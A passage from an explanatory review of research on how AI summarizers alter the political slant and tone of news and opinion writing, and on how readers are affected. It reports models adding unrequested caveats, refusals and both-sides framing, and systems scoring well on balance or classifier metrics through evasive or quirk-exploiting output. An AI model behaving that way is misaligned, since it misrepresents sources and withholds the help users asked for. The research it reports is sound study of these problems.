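In the browser audit, summaries removed an article's slant more often when it opposed the outlet's. The same was true of stance toward Republicans. Summaries softened 50% of pro-Republican articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 39% in centrist ones. They softened 31% of anti-Republican articles in right-leaning outlets, compared with 23% in centrist ones. When summaries gave neutral articles a slant, it was usually the outlet's. In right-leaning outlets, 9% of neutral articles received right-leaning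 summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. In left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones.

A model that associated Fox News with conservative articles and MSNBC with liberal ones could produce all of this. Park and Kim's experiment shows that models do make such associations, but gives little reason to think that they strongly affect summaries. Errors in labeling rare stances remain a plausible alternative explanation. Showing a browser the same article under several mastheads would help settle the question. Even if the outlet's name matters, it would not favor the left or the right overall. It would make dissenting articles look more like the rest of their publication, whether those articles are conservative or liberal.

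### How neutral a "neutral" summary is

Another way to look for a political lean is to compare a model's default summary with deliberately partisan ones. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote a default, a pro-Democratic and a pro-Republican summary of each article.

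The team then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan kind. If a classifier struggles, the two kinds must be similar. The polarization index is the difference between the two accuracies:

P = accuracy(Democratic vs. default) − accuracy(Republican vs. default)

A negative index means that the default summaries were harder to tell from the pro-Democratic ones, which Vijay and colleagues interpret as a Democratic bias. The index was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic and averaged −2.83 percentage points. The most negative value was −9.49, for Google's PaLM 2 on guns. Vicuna, a small open model, averaged −0.04.

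The direction is consistent, but the index is a weak measure of bias in summarizing. Classifiers trained and tested on summaries from the same model had difficulty distinguishing default summaries from partisan ones. They averaged 55.5% accuracy for Democratic summaries and 58.0% for Republican ones, when guessing would give 50%. Three of the four models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and all four are now old. Vijay and colleagues published the work as a student abstract, a short format for early results, in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference.

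More importantly, the index does not account for the slant of the source. A faithful default summary of a left-leaning article should resemble the pro-Democratic version. On guns, the words most typical of pro-Democratic summaries were "gun", "strict", "violence", "control" and "shooting", most of which would appear in any plain account of a shooting. A default summary could therefore also resemble the pro-Democratic version simply because both described the event, while the pro-Republican version focused on something else.

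The index also depends on how models respond to partisan instructions. If a model exaggerates when asked for a pro-Republican summary, that summary will be easy to recognize, and the model's default summary will look Democratic by comparison. If it largely ignores the request, the default summary will look Republican. Some of the newer models that Kennedy and colleagues tested had more trouble writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones, so an index calculated for them might well change sign even if their default summaries stayed the same.

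### Other models and other countries

Xia and colleagues cite one other study that directly compares summaries of liberal and conservative news, *What Stays and What Goes* (2026), a short conference paper by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi. According to Xia and colleagues, it tested chatbots with custom prompts and found that summarizing reduced ideological bias and that the summaries differed between liberal and conservative outlets. In the browser audit, the differences between the two sides vary so much by browser that a finding about one chatbot may not apply to another.

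The direction of any lean also seems to vary by model. When Huang and colleagues gave models equal numbers of left, center and right articles, the summaries by Llama 3 models leaned right, while those by some small Qwen 2.5 models leaned left. The classifier used to measure lean may be unreliable on centrist text, but it scored every model the same way, so its errors are less likely to explain the differences between model families. These results are evidence against the common assumption that language models always tilt summaries to the left.

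Nearly all of this research concerns American news in English. The main exception is Cunningham and colleagues' study of European Parliament debates. It found an advantage for left-of-center parties, but this was mostly a difference in who got mentioned. The study doesn't show whether the models softened what right-wing speakers said.

American results may not carry over to other countries, partly because "left" and "right" mean different things there. The audit's judge used definitions from US politics, which count support for public welfare spending as left-leaning, so it could rate a British Conservative who defended the National Health Service as left-wing. The same problem affects foreign news in American outlets. A summary of an article about Gaza can shift "right" on an American scale, but that shift is a poor measure of how the summary treats Israelis or Palestinians. *Language Models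 and Public Perceptions of Antisemitism and Islamophobia*, a research project at UCLA, examines how summaries change the framing and facts of news about Israel and Palestine as well as its political lean, and uses surveys to study the effect on readers.

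## Why models do this, and methods that preserve a source's position

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their browser audit cannot identify what causes the distortions, and the companies keep much about their models and instructions private. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may contribute.

### Compression and example summaries

Shortening a text can make it less emotional even if the summarizer has no preference for calm wording. In *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the emotional language in American news articles and in summaries by several systems. They used a language model to pick out the words that conveyed an attitude, then scored those words for emotional intensity with a published word list. The articles scored 2.44, and the summaries by LexRank, an older extractive system, scored 1.99. LexRank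 only copies sentences, so its lower score must come from leaving out some of the charged words rather than softening them.

Compression is a weaker explanation for the differences between browsers. All three shortened the same articles, but Edge softened anger far more often than Comet. Summary length could still account for part of that gap, because Xia and colleagues adjusted their comparison of tone for article length but not summary length. Compression also cannot explain why models often continue angry social media posts in a calmer tone.

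Models may also learn to change a text's stance from the examples used to train them. Many summarization systems learned from collections that pair news articles with reference summaries, such as CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the creators of P3SUM, more than half of these references had a different political label from their article. The direction of the change differed sharply between the two collections:

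| Collection | Reference further left than article | Same label | Reference further right than article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| XSum | 9% | 39% | 52% |

In XSum, 38% of the references moved from left to right. But XSum's references are single sentences, and the classifier may tend to call very short texts right-leaning. If models learn to shift stance from the references, those trained on XSum should drift right and those trained on CNN/DailyMail should drift left. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained on each collection, would test this.

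In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT an article with its reference summary, then gave it the article again and asked for a summary. ChatGPT's summary was more likely to shift left or right when the reference had shifted in the same direction. This is weak evidence about training, because ChatGPT had just read a summary of that article and could have borrowed its wording. The two collections also matter less for current assistants, which developers train on many other kinds of data.

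### Training that rewards caution

Developers commonly train assistants by having a person or a model judge pick the better of two answers, then making the preferred kind more likely. If the people judging slightly prefer calm wording, the model can end up with a strong habit of using it.

Suppose raters choose a calm summary over a heated one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a standard version of this training, the best-scoring model multiplies its original odds of writing the calm version by

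1.5^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the model's earlier behavior. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that originally wrote calm and heated summaries equally often would then write the calm kind about 98% of the time. This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that raters really prefer calm summaries of angry columns.

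Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models favor centrist wording. They note that Grok 4, whose developer xAI emphasizes avoiding needless refusals, wrote slanted summaries on request more reliably than the other models. However, they tested only finished models, not versions from before safety training.

Their results fit this explanation only loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic both invest heavily in safety training, yet the judge recognized the requested slant in 89% of GPT-5's left-leaning summaries and 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, compared with 52% for DeepSeek V3.2. Also, when the instruction was to be faithful, Grok 4's summaries matched the article's label only slightly more often than Gemini 3 Pro's (44.2% versus 43.5%).

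There is better evidence that rewarding balance can produce hedging. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. They report that rewarding only balanced rhetoric pushes a model toward caveats, refusals and both-sides answers. An answer that commits to nothing counts as balanced, so the model can earn the reward without helping the user.

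Phan and colleagues also measured how often models volunteered caveats or counterarguments when a user asked for only one side of a political dispute. The rate was 42% for Claude Opus 4.7, 37% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30% for Grok 4.3 and 27% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These requests weren't for summaries, but a model that often adds the other side could plausibly do the same when summarizing a columnist's argument. That would explain invented balance better than compression does.

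### Developers' rules and hidden instructions

Some developers publish rules for political content. According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, sets neutrality goals. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its Claude website (the instructions the model receives before the user's message), which includes a passage on political even-handedness. A rule meant for questions about abortion could, like the broadcasters' criteria, lead a model to add an opposing view when it summarizes a column about abortion.

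Phan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's passage. They gave the model matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Fox News and MSNBC. GPT-5.5 scored how evenly Claude treated each pair in its rhetoric and how directly it answered. Adding the passage raised the score for even rhetoric from 39.3% to 50.8%, but lowered the score for direct answers from 64.3% to 52.4%. Many answers went from fully helpful to partly helpful.

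This experiment is the clearest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, because it changed only the instructions and kept the model and requests the same. The model was asked to praise, criticize or argue, not summarize, so the size of the effect on summaries is unknown. The experiment also shows why results from testing a model through its API may not apply to a website or browser that uses the same model.

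Hidden instructions could also explain some of the differences between browsers. Edge promised a "neutral" summary more often for pro-Republican articles, which would be consistent with either an instruction to handle political content carefully or a habit the model learned in training. The browsers may also extract different text from the same page, which would affect the summaries even without any political instructions. Microsoft could settle much of this by running Edge's model on the same articles with and without its hidden instructions, but outsiders can't run that test.

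### Steering a draft toward the article's stance

Liu and colleagues built P3SUM to correct a summary's stance while the system is still writing it. A classifier that judged an ordinary language model's work midway would see only the beginning of the summary. P3SUM instead uses a diffusion model, which drafts every word position at once and then refines the whole draft repeatedly. It works as follows:

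1. A classifier labels the article left, center or right, and this label becomes the target.
2. The model starts from random scores for every possible word in every position and predicts a complete summary.
3. The classifier estimates how well that draft fits the target label.
4. The program works out which changes to the word scores would improve the fit, and adjusts the scores slightly in that direction.
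5. It adds some noise to the result, and the model predicts a new draft. After 1,000 rounds, the highest-scoring words become the summary.

The adjustment is

new scores = old scores + λ × ∇f(target label | draft)

Here f is the classifier's score for the target label, ∇f is the direction of change that raises it fastest, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the only options for the next word after "The columnist" are "questions", with a score of 1.0, and "attacks", with a score of 0.6. Their probabilities are then 60% and 40%. If "attacks" fits the article's label better, the adjustment might lower the score for "questions" to 0.5 and raise the score for "attacks" to 1.1, which would give "attacks" a probability of 65%.

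Liu and colleagues compared P3SUM with six other systems, each with and without an instruction to preserve the author's stance. The table shows how often the summary's label matched the article's.

| Collection | P3SUM | Best other result | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 55.3% | 48.7% | 6.7 |
| XSum | 54.8% | 53.2% | 1.6 |
| POLITICS | 54.4% | 53.5% | 0.8 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 13.7%" is relative to the 48.7% in the first row. The steering clearly has an effect, since turning it off cut the success rate to 39.5% on CNN/DailyMail and 33.7% on POLITICS, a collection of political news. But on XSum, the rate fell by only 2.3 points.

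Even these modest gains may overstate how well P3SUM preserves an author's position, because the same classifier both steers and scores the summaries. A system can score better by exploiting a classifier's quirks without producing more faithful summaries. P3SUM still missed the target label about 45% of the time, which is a bad sign given that it was optimizing directly for this test.

One of the paper's examples shows that a summary can get the right political label and still be poor. An article about the 2020 election said that a Republican Senate, a conservative Supreme Court and hostile Trump supporters would limit Joe Biden's response to the country's problems. T5, one of the older systems, repeated this almost word for word. The classifier labeled T5's summary left-leaning, and Liu and colleagues criticized it for the false claim about the Senate, which Democrats won. But the claim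 came from the article, so T5 had reported it faithfully. The classifier gave P3SUM's summary the correct "center" label, but that summary described differences between groups of voters and didn't mention Biden.

P3SUM scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic factual-consistency test, slightly below Pegasus (0.94) and above ChatGPT (0.89). Its wording overlapped less with the reference summaries than that of BRIO, the highest-scoring system on this measure (29.0 against 33.2 on CNN/DailyMail), but this is hard to count as a loss because Liu and colleagues consider the references distorted. A more obvious drawback is that the 1,000 rounds of refinement make P3SUM slow. Someone could also set the target label to "right" for a left-wing article, so Liu and colleagues planned to restrict access to the trained model.

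### Writing several drafts and choosing one

A model that usually drops a claim may still keep it in an occasional draft. If a model includes the columnist's call to remove Senator Hale in 20% of its drafts, the chance that at least one of nine independent drafts includes it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. Selecting the best draft can recover a claim that a single draft would probably omit, as long as the judge recognizes it. The method can't help if the model never writes the claim.

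Ri, Deas and McKeown tested this approach, known as reranking, in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to summarize one political side at a time from opinion passages in PoliSum. It wrote nine summaries, and a second model scored each for how many of the main arguments it included and whether the passages supported its content. They kept the summary with the best scores.

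They then used the same scores to train Llama. From each set of drafts, they paired higher-scoring summaries with lower-scoring ones and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This moves most of the computation from use to training, so the finished model doesn't need to write nine drafts for each summary.

People then marked the key points in the passages and the summaries. Reranking raised claim recall from 34.7% to 41.0% and claim support from 64.2% to 67.3%. With the additional training, the figures were 43.7% and 72.4%. The next table gives the average number of key points per summary, including two prompt-based methods. In Self-Refine, a model criticizes and revises its own draft. In Debate, several copies of a model revise their answers after reading one another's.

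| Method | Kept | Omitted | Added without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.76 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Self-Refine | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine drafts | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on ranked drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

All the averages are multiples of 1/68, so each probably comes from 68 ratings. With so few ratings, the gain from choosing among nine drafts (0.21 key points) could be chance. The gain from training (0.38) is less likely to be chance. Neither gain came from copying more text from the passages. Even the best method omitted more key points than it kept. Choosing among nine drafts also requires generating nine times as much text, plus scoring the drafts.

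A summary can also score well and still weaken an accusation or demand. In one example, left-leaning passages criticized Biden's "fumbling" and called on Democrats to "dump Biden". The trained model's summary quoted "fumbling" but turned the demand into worries about his leadership style and the party's chances of re-election. Ri and colleagues credited this summary with all three points that an annotator had marked, while the original model's summary had only one. Yet a reader of the trained model's summary would not learn that anyone wanted Biden replaced.

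### Prompts, quotations and separate summaries

Asking a model to preserve the author's position takes much less work than retraining it. In the P3SUM tests, this instruction had no consistent effect on Vicuna, Falcon and Llama 2. The success rate rose in five of nine comparisons and fell in four, with changes ranging from a 7.2-point loss to an 8.5-point gain. These models date from 2023 and follow instructions less reliably than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of whether a careful prompt would work now.

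Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on newer models, using news articles from FairNews. One prompt contained instructions for summarizing fairly, and another assigned the model the role of a fair summarizer. A structured prompt listed steps, such as identifying viewpoints and representing them in proportion. The last prompt also included each publisher's political leaning.

The results depended heavily on the model. The structured prompt gave the most consistent results, while the prompt that included publishers' leanings made the summaries worse overall. Extra information about an outlet may give a model more to distort, since outlet names can already influence how it labels an article. The prompt tests used medium-sized models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B, because these had often done better than larger ones in the main fairness tests.

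None of the prompts much changed how well the summaries preserved sentiment toward named people and organizations. Huang and colleagues chose the two names that appeared most often in both the articles and the summary, then used a classifier to compare the sentiment toward each name in the articles and in the summary. They suspect that models represent these attitudes too deeply for a prompt to change, but they didn't test that. Classifier errors could also hide small improvements, particularly with only two names per event.

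The team also had the largest model in each family compare summaries by all the models in that family and select the fairest. For Llama 3, this made the political sides more equal without much change elsewhere. For Qwen 2.5, it changed almost nothing, and for Gemma 3 it improved one measure of fairness but worsened others. Sentiment toward named people again showed no clear gain. Ri and colleagues may have had more success with selection because their judge looked for main arguments and unsupported content, which are easier to check than overall fairness.

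Quoting a writer's charged words may also help, though few, if any, studies have measured its effect. "The columnist says Hale 'sold out' riders" preserves the columnist's accusation and shows that the wording is hers. Software can easily check that the quoted words appear in the source, which would catch altered quotations like those in the broadcasters' study. But a short quotation can sound skeptical, and Phan and colleagues list such "scare quotes" among the ways a model can subtly undermine one side. A longer quotation, such as "Hale sold out every rider in this city", would reduce that risk but take up more of the summary.

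For collections of opinions, a system can write a separate summary for each side, as Deas and McKeown asked models to do with PoliSum. This should reduce blending, because no sentence has to represent both sides. But someone must decide in advance what the sides are, and the summaries may leave out a commentator who fits neither. The format does not suit a single column, because a model asked for both "the left's view" and "the right's view" would have to invent one of them.

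### Methods designed to remove slant

Several research systems are designed to do the opposite, combining left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event into one neutral account. That is reasonable for a news digest, but the same training would distort a summary of a single opinion column.

*NeuS* (2022), an early example, scores framing bias by looking for emotionally charged words in a summary, ignoring any that also appear in a neutral reference summary. If the reference contains "riot", a system isn't penalized for using the word. A summary of the transit column that quoted "sold out" could be scored as biased just for repeating the columnist's accusation, unless the reference also included the phrase.

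Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, train a model to reduce the difference between articles from opposite political sides. Their loss, the number that training tries to minimize, grows with the difference in polarity between the two sides. They report that the method works best against skewed selection of information. This could restore facts to a digest that one outlet left out, but in a single column the author's selection of facts is part of the argument.

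NeutraSum, the system that Liu, Luo and colleagues built, combines three losses with equal weight. One rewards similarity to summaries written by experts at AllSides. Another moves the summary away from partisan articles and toward the expert summaries in the model's internal representation. The third, called the equal-distance loss, is

loss = |similarity to left-leaning articles − similarity to right-leaning articles|

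A faithful summary of a left-wing column might have a similarity of 0.8 to left-leaning articles and 0.3 to right-leaning ones, for a loss of 0.5. A vague summary, such as "The article discusses a transit bill", might have a similarity of 0.4 to both, for a loss of zero, because it takes no position. The other losses encourage the model to include real content, but none rewards it for preserving a single author's position.

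NeutraSum had modest success by its own standard. Its summaries scored 1.72 for emotional intensity, compared with 1.81 for the best version of *NeuS* and 1.48 for the expert summaries. They recovered 53% of the words in the expert summaries, compared with 35% for that version of *NeuS*. LexRank recovered 57% by copying sentences, so high word recall doesn't require a neutralizing method.

A calm summary can still get events wrong. In one example, a right-leaning article said that Biden had canceled a trip to Chicago amid stalled negotiations over infrastructure legislation, and a centrist article described a partisan divide over federal funding and the debt ceiling. NeutraSum produced a summary in which Biden canceled the trip amid the divide over funding and the debt ceiling. Liu, Luo and colleagues present this as a success in selecting unbiased material, but in the excerpts they print,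 neither article connects the trip with the debt ceiling.

### Training models to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training to make a model treat opposing political subjects alike. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 500 prompts for balanced rhetoric and another 500 for direct, useful answers. For each topic in the first group, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. A judge then rated where the model's answer fell between the two on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 earning the highest reward.

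To keep empty answers from scoring well, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. Suppose an evasive answer scores 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness. Its combined reward is 0, whereas averaging the two scores would have given it 0.5. For prompts in the second group, they rewarded only helpfulness.

The training raised Qwen's score for even rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score for direct answers from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were the highest in the comparison, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge for the final results was a different model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen merely learned one judge's preferences. Qwen also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test, developed by Anthropic researchers, of whether models help both political sides equally.

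These results don't show that the training would improve summaries, because Phan and colleagues tested requests for arguments, such as "Argue that capitalism is bad". After training, the model also volunteered opposing views slightly more often on the Anthropic test, in 43% of answers compared with 39%. That would be a fault in a summary of one author's column. Rewarding a model for landing midway between left and right would make summaries worse, since a summary of a left-wing column should report a left-wing position.

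Developers could adapt the method by rewarding a model for staying close to each source and treating mirrored pairs alike. Rewarding consistency alone would not be enough. If one column accuses a Democrat of treachery and its mirror image accuses a Republican, a model that writes "raises concerns" for both is consistent but has softened both. Developers could remove the advantage of softening them equally by multiplying the consistency reward by the share of each column's accusations that the summary keeps at full strength.

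## What altered summaries do to readers, and whether softening is a fault

Whether these methods are worth using depends partly on how altered summaries affect readers. AI summaries can change what readers remember, think and buy. But few, if any, researchers have given some people a partisan article and others its summary, then compared their hostility, trust or understanding of the other side. Xia and colleagues call for such experiments because their browser audit measured only the texts. The university project on news about Israel and Palestine doesn't seem to have published its reader surveys yet.

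### Memory

The clearest effect on memory comes from a study with no political content. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarize two short animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. The test is too small to give a general error rate, but the omission is striking in a 25-second video where little else happens.

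In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of two videos, in which a car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary that named either the correct sign or the wrong one, then answered questions about the video. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports accuracy of 83.6% after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary didn't protect them.

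The researchers planted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment shows what a plain factual error can do to memory but doesn't test softening. It also applies best to people who already know the source, such as someone who reads the transit column on Monday and a summary of it on Wednesday. Someone who reads only the summary has no memory of the column to distort.

A much older experiment, done without AI, tested something closer to softening. As SmarterArticles recounts, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents in 1974 and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit" or "bumped". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, although there was none in the film. Changing "accuses" to "raises concerns" could plausibly leave readers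 with a milder memory of the column in the same way.

*Slip through the chat* reports a memory experiment in which 180 people read three articles, one of them about Thai politics after the 2023 election. Some then read AI summaries of the articles or discussed them with a chatbot, and some of those summaries and chats contained false information. The misleading chatbot made false memories about 2.9 times as likely as reading the articles alone, while misleading summaries seem to have had a much weaker effect. However, the false information was planted deliberately, and the other two articles had nothing to do with partisan politics.

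### Opinions and decisions

Emphasis can move opinions even when every fact is right. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968 demanding courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. The team then asked for their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

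Readers of GPT-4o's default accounts averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. The difference, 0.14 standard deviations, is equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step to the left. A deliberately liberal framing had twice the effect, and a conservative one moved opinion about 0.1 points to the right. The default effect is fragile, since it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Still, the result suggests that a summary that leaves out the accusations against Senator Hale could give readers a slightly better opinion of him, even if everything in it was true.

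Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated topics. People who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none did. The comparison was with no summary, so an ordinary article making the same case might have had the same effect.

Tone can influence decisions too, at least in shopping. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, and 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews. UC San Diego's own account, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, says customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but that is roughly the difference in percentage points, and the relative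 increase was 60%. Effects on political views would probably be smaller, because most people have firmer opinions about a party than about an unfamiliar product.

### Milder wording and trust

The closest test of softened political text used headlines rather than summaries. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, took the ten MSNBC opinion headlines, with their teasers, that conservatives had trusted least in a pretest. For the first study, OpenAI's o3-mini only replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". For the second, it could rephrase whole sentences to lower their intensity and match "a conservative communication style". One example in its instructions turned "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" into "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House".

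The milder synonyms had no significant effect on how 176 Republicans rated the headlines, but reframing them did. On seven-point scales, 176 conservatives rated the reframed headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy than the originals and 0.34 points less biased against conservatives. Trust also rose by 0.16 points among 172 liberals, MSNBC's own side.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to read across party lines, but the rewriting that gained trust was also less faithful. When other conservatives compared the headlines side by side, they judged that reframing had changed a factual claim 38.1% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the synonyms. In a summary, "Concerns grow" would both soften the source and make an attribution error, like "Critics worry" in the transit summary.

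Reframing weakened the charges and also presented them as somebody's opinion, as in "viewed as permitting discrimination", and it is unclear which change won the readers over. A faithful summary also presents charges as opinion when it uses a phrase like "the columnist argues". Testing a version that attributes the original charge to the columnist by name, without weakening it, would show whether readers need weaker charges or only clear attribution.

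That test would need real readers. Feroz and Kunst also had six language models play the participants, and all six rated the headlines with milder synonyms as less biased and more trustworthy, although the real Republicans had not. A company that checked its summaries on simulated readers could conclude that softening worked when it had no effect on people.

### The case for softening

One argument for softening has four steps:

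1. Hostile political media make people more hostile to the other side.
2. Angry wording causes much of that hostility.
3. Summaries without the angry wording therefore cause less of it.
4. Less hostility is worth some loss of accuracy about what the author said.

Xia and colleagues cite good evidence linking partisan news to polarization and to hostility toward the other party. The role of wording is less certain. If a column makes readers dislike a senator's party by saying that he took money and cut their buses, using politer synonyms won't reduce that dislike much. The headline study found no effect from synonyms, which fits that view, although it measured trust rather than hostility.

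A calm summary can keep the accusation, so the argument may also be wrong to assume a trade-off between calm and accuracy. Weakening "accuses Hale of selling out riders" to "questions Hale's record on buses" makes sense only if it reduces hostility further, and by enough to make up for misreporting the columnist.

A softened summary misrepresents the columnist, though it may give a truer picture of other people who share the columnist's views. A defender of softening could argue that it does, since columnists are angrier than most of those people. But a reader who wants to know what those people think needs a poll or a wider range of sources rather than a summary of one column.

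The better argument for softening is that negative reporting drives some people away from news and politics, and a calm digest might bring a few of them back. In the headline study, reframing made participants with low trust in the media more open to considering the article's perspective (by 0.29 points), while the effect on those with high trust was not significant. A person who would never have opened the transit column may be better off knowing vaguely that someone objects to bus cuts than knowing nothing. But people who say in a survey that they are open to an article may not read it. The browser summaries were also less vivid than the articles, which could lose readers as well as gain them.

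People sometimes want softening. A mediator may restate "You sold us out" as "You felt that the bill ignored riders" so that two sides can keep talking. But the speaker hears the restatement and can object to it, whereas a columnist usually doesn't see the summary.

### What softening costs

Anger and accusation are part of what an author says. Because every summary leaves things out and a writer's anger may add nothing to her argument, a summary can fairly drop her insults, but not change what she accuses someone of. As Xia and colleagues note, a writer's tone can also convey how important and urgent she thinks an event is. A summary can report her anger in four words, such as "In an angry column."

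Softening can also make a source look less extreme than it is. Suppose 30 of a website's 100 articles describe a minority as subhuman, and summaries turn 20 of those into "concerns about immigration". Someone who read only the summaries would find dehumanizing claims in 10% of the articles instead of 30%. This matters more in a digest of unfamiliar sources than when readers have the original page open in a browser or already know the site's reputation.

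Warning readers in general terms that AI summaries can mislead may not be enough, because people can be influenced by a summary they distrust. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants were skeptical of AI summaries and said they preferred user reviews. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

Misrepresentation also wrongs authors, even when it makes them sound more reasonable. The columnist wants voters to remove Hale, and a summary that says only that she worries about buses makes her look timid to her allies. Liberals in the headline study did not mind milder versions of their own side's headlines, but this does not settle whether softening wrongs authors, because each participant rated only one version of a headline and could not tell what the original had said.

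Softening can also make a biased source look neutral. Readers can tell from charged language that a writer has taken a side, and without it they may be less skeptical. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In its experiment with 2,144 people, a language model was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. If signs of bias in a column have the same effect, removing them would make its claims more persuasive.

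Supporters of softening can reply that partisans often dismiss accurate reporting because it comes from the other side, so making them less suspicious could help them learn something true. Both camps describe the same rise in trust but disagree about whether the source deserves it. If a summary convinces both conservatives and liberals that Hale took $200,000, it is useful if he did, but if he took $20,000, it spreads an error to people who would have doubted the original. A summarizer that softens every angry text raises trust in both cases, and the headline study didn't measure whether the trust was deserved.

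### Four readers with different needs

Perhaps the right degree of calming depends on what the summary is for. Four cases make this easier to judge.

A commuter wants a quick digest of the morning's news. "A columnist attacks Senator Hale over bus cuts and urges voters to remove him" gives her the main point in 14 words. It leaves out the donations, the phrase "sold out" and the bridge repair, and it is unlikely to upset her. If she finds political quarrels upsetting, the digest can skip opinion columns. Either option serves her better than "A columnist discusses transit policy", which takes time to read but doesn't tell her what the column says.

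A voter comparing candidates needs to see how they differ, and softening both equally can hide that. Suppose one candidate says her opponent is a traitor who belongs in prison, and he says her budget doesn't add up. If those charges rate 9 and 3 out of 10 for severity, a summarizer that halves severity reduces them to 4.5 and 1.5, and the gap shrinks from six points to three. Both candidates' words are softened by the same proportion, but the one who made the wilder accusation benefits more.

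A moderator judging a threat needs the exact words. Suppose a post about a senator reads, "Hale catches the 7:40 bus. He won't be catching it much longer." The post arguably supports the calm summary "The user predicts that Senator Hale will stop taking the bus", but that summary leaves out what may be a threat to kill him. Sharpening would be harmful too. A summary that called the post a death threat could get an innocent person banned, since the writer might only expect the route to close. A summary can help the moderator decide which posts to open first, but she should read the post itself before acting on it.

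A historian studying how bitter the transit dispute became would use the columnist's anger as evidence. She needs to know that the columnist wrote "sold out" and not "let down", but no short summary can preserve every such choice. She can reasonably expect a summary to help her find the column, though. If the summary reads "A columnist questions the transit bill", she might skip one of the angriest pieces in the collection.

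None of these readers benefits from a weaker accusation. The purpose-based answer is right that purpose affects how much detail and original wording a summary should include, from very little for the commuter to all of it for the moderator. But it fails as a general defense of softening, because purpose doesn't justify reporting an accusation as a concern.

### When one summary has to serve everyone

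A browser or search engine also rarely knows why someone wants a summary. The commuter is a voter too, and she may forward the digest to a colleague who treats it as a record of what the columnist said. Asking every user would be tiresome, and many wouldn't know their purpose in advance.

The sensible default is calm wording that keeps each charge at full strength and attributes it to whoever made it, because readers can easily tone down a charge but can't restore one that was left out. As the transit column showed, this takes little extra space. It won't satisfy the moderator or the historian, so the summary should also link to the original. A user who wants a gentler restatement can ask for one, and the assistant can label it so that nobody mistakes it for the columnist's position.

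### Repeating abuse

Faithful summaries could also spread abuse. If a post accuses a named schoolteacher of a sexual offense, an accurate summary may carry the accusation to thousands of people who would never have seen the post. Attribution helps but may not be enough, because a reader can forget who made the accusation and still remember the teacher's name. The stop-sign experiment gives some reason for concern, because participants absorbed the planted error even when they knew a machine had written the summary.

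When a post contains a detail that would be harmful to repeat, the summary should withhold it openly. For example, "The post accuses a local teacher of a sexual offense and gives no evidence" conveys how serious the post is without identifying the teacher. The same approach works for slurs, home addresses and instructions for violence. It works less well for a senator accused of taking money, because voters can't assess the charge unless they know who is accused. Developers will have to distinguish public figures from private people, and some people, such as a teacher running for the school board, will be both.

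## How the errors enter search results and archives

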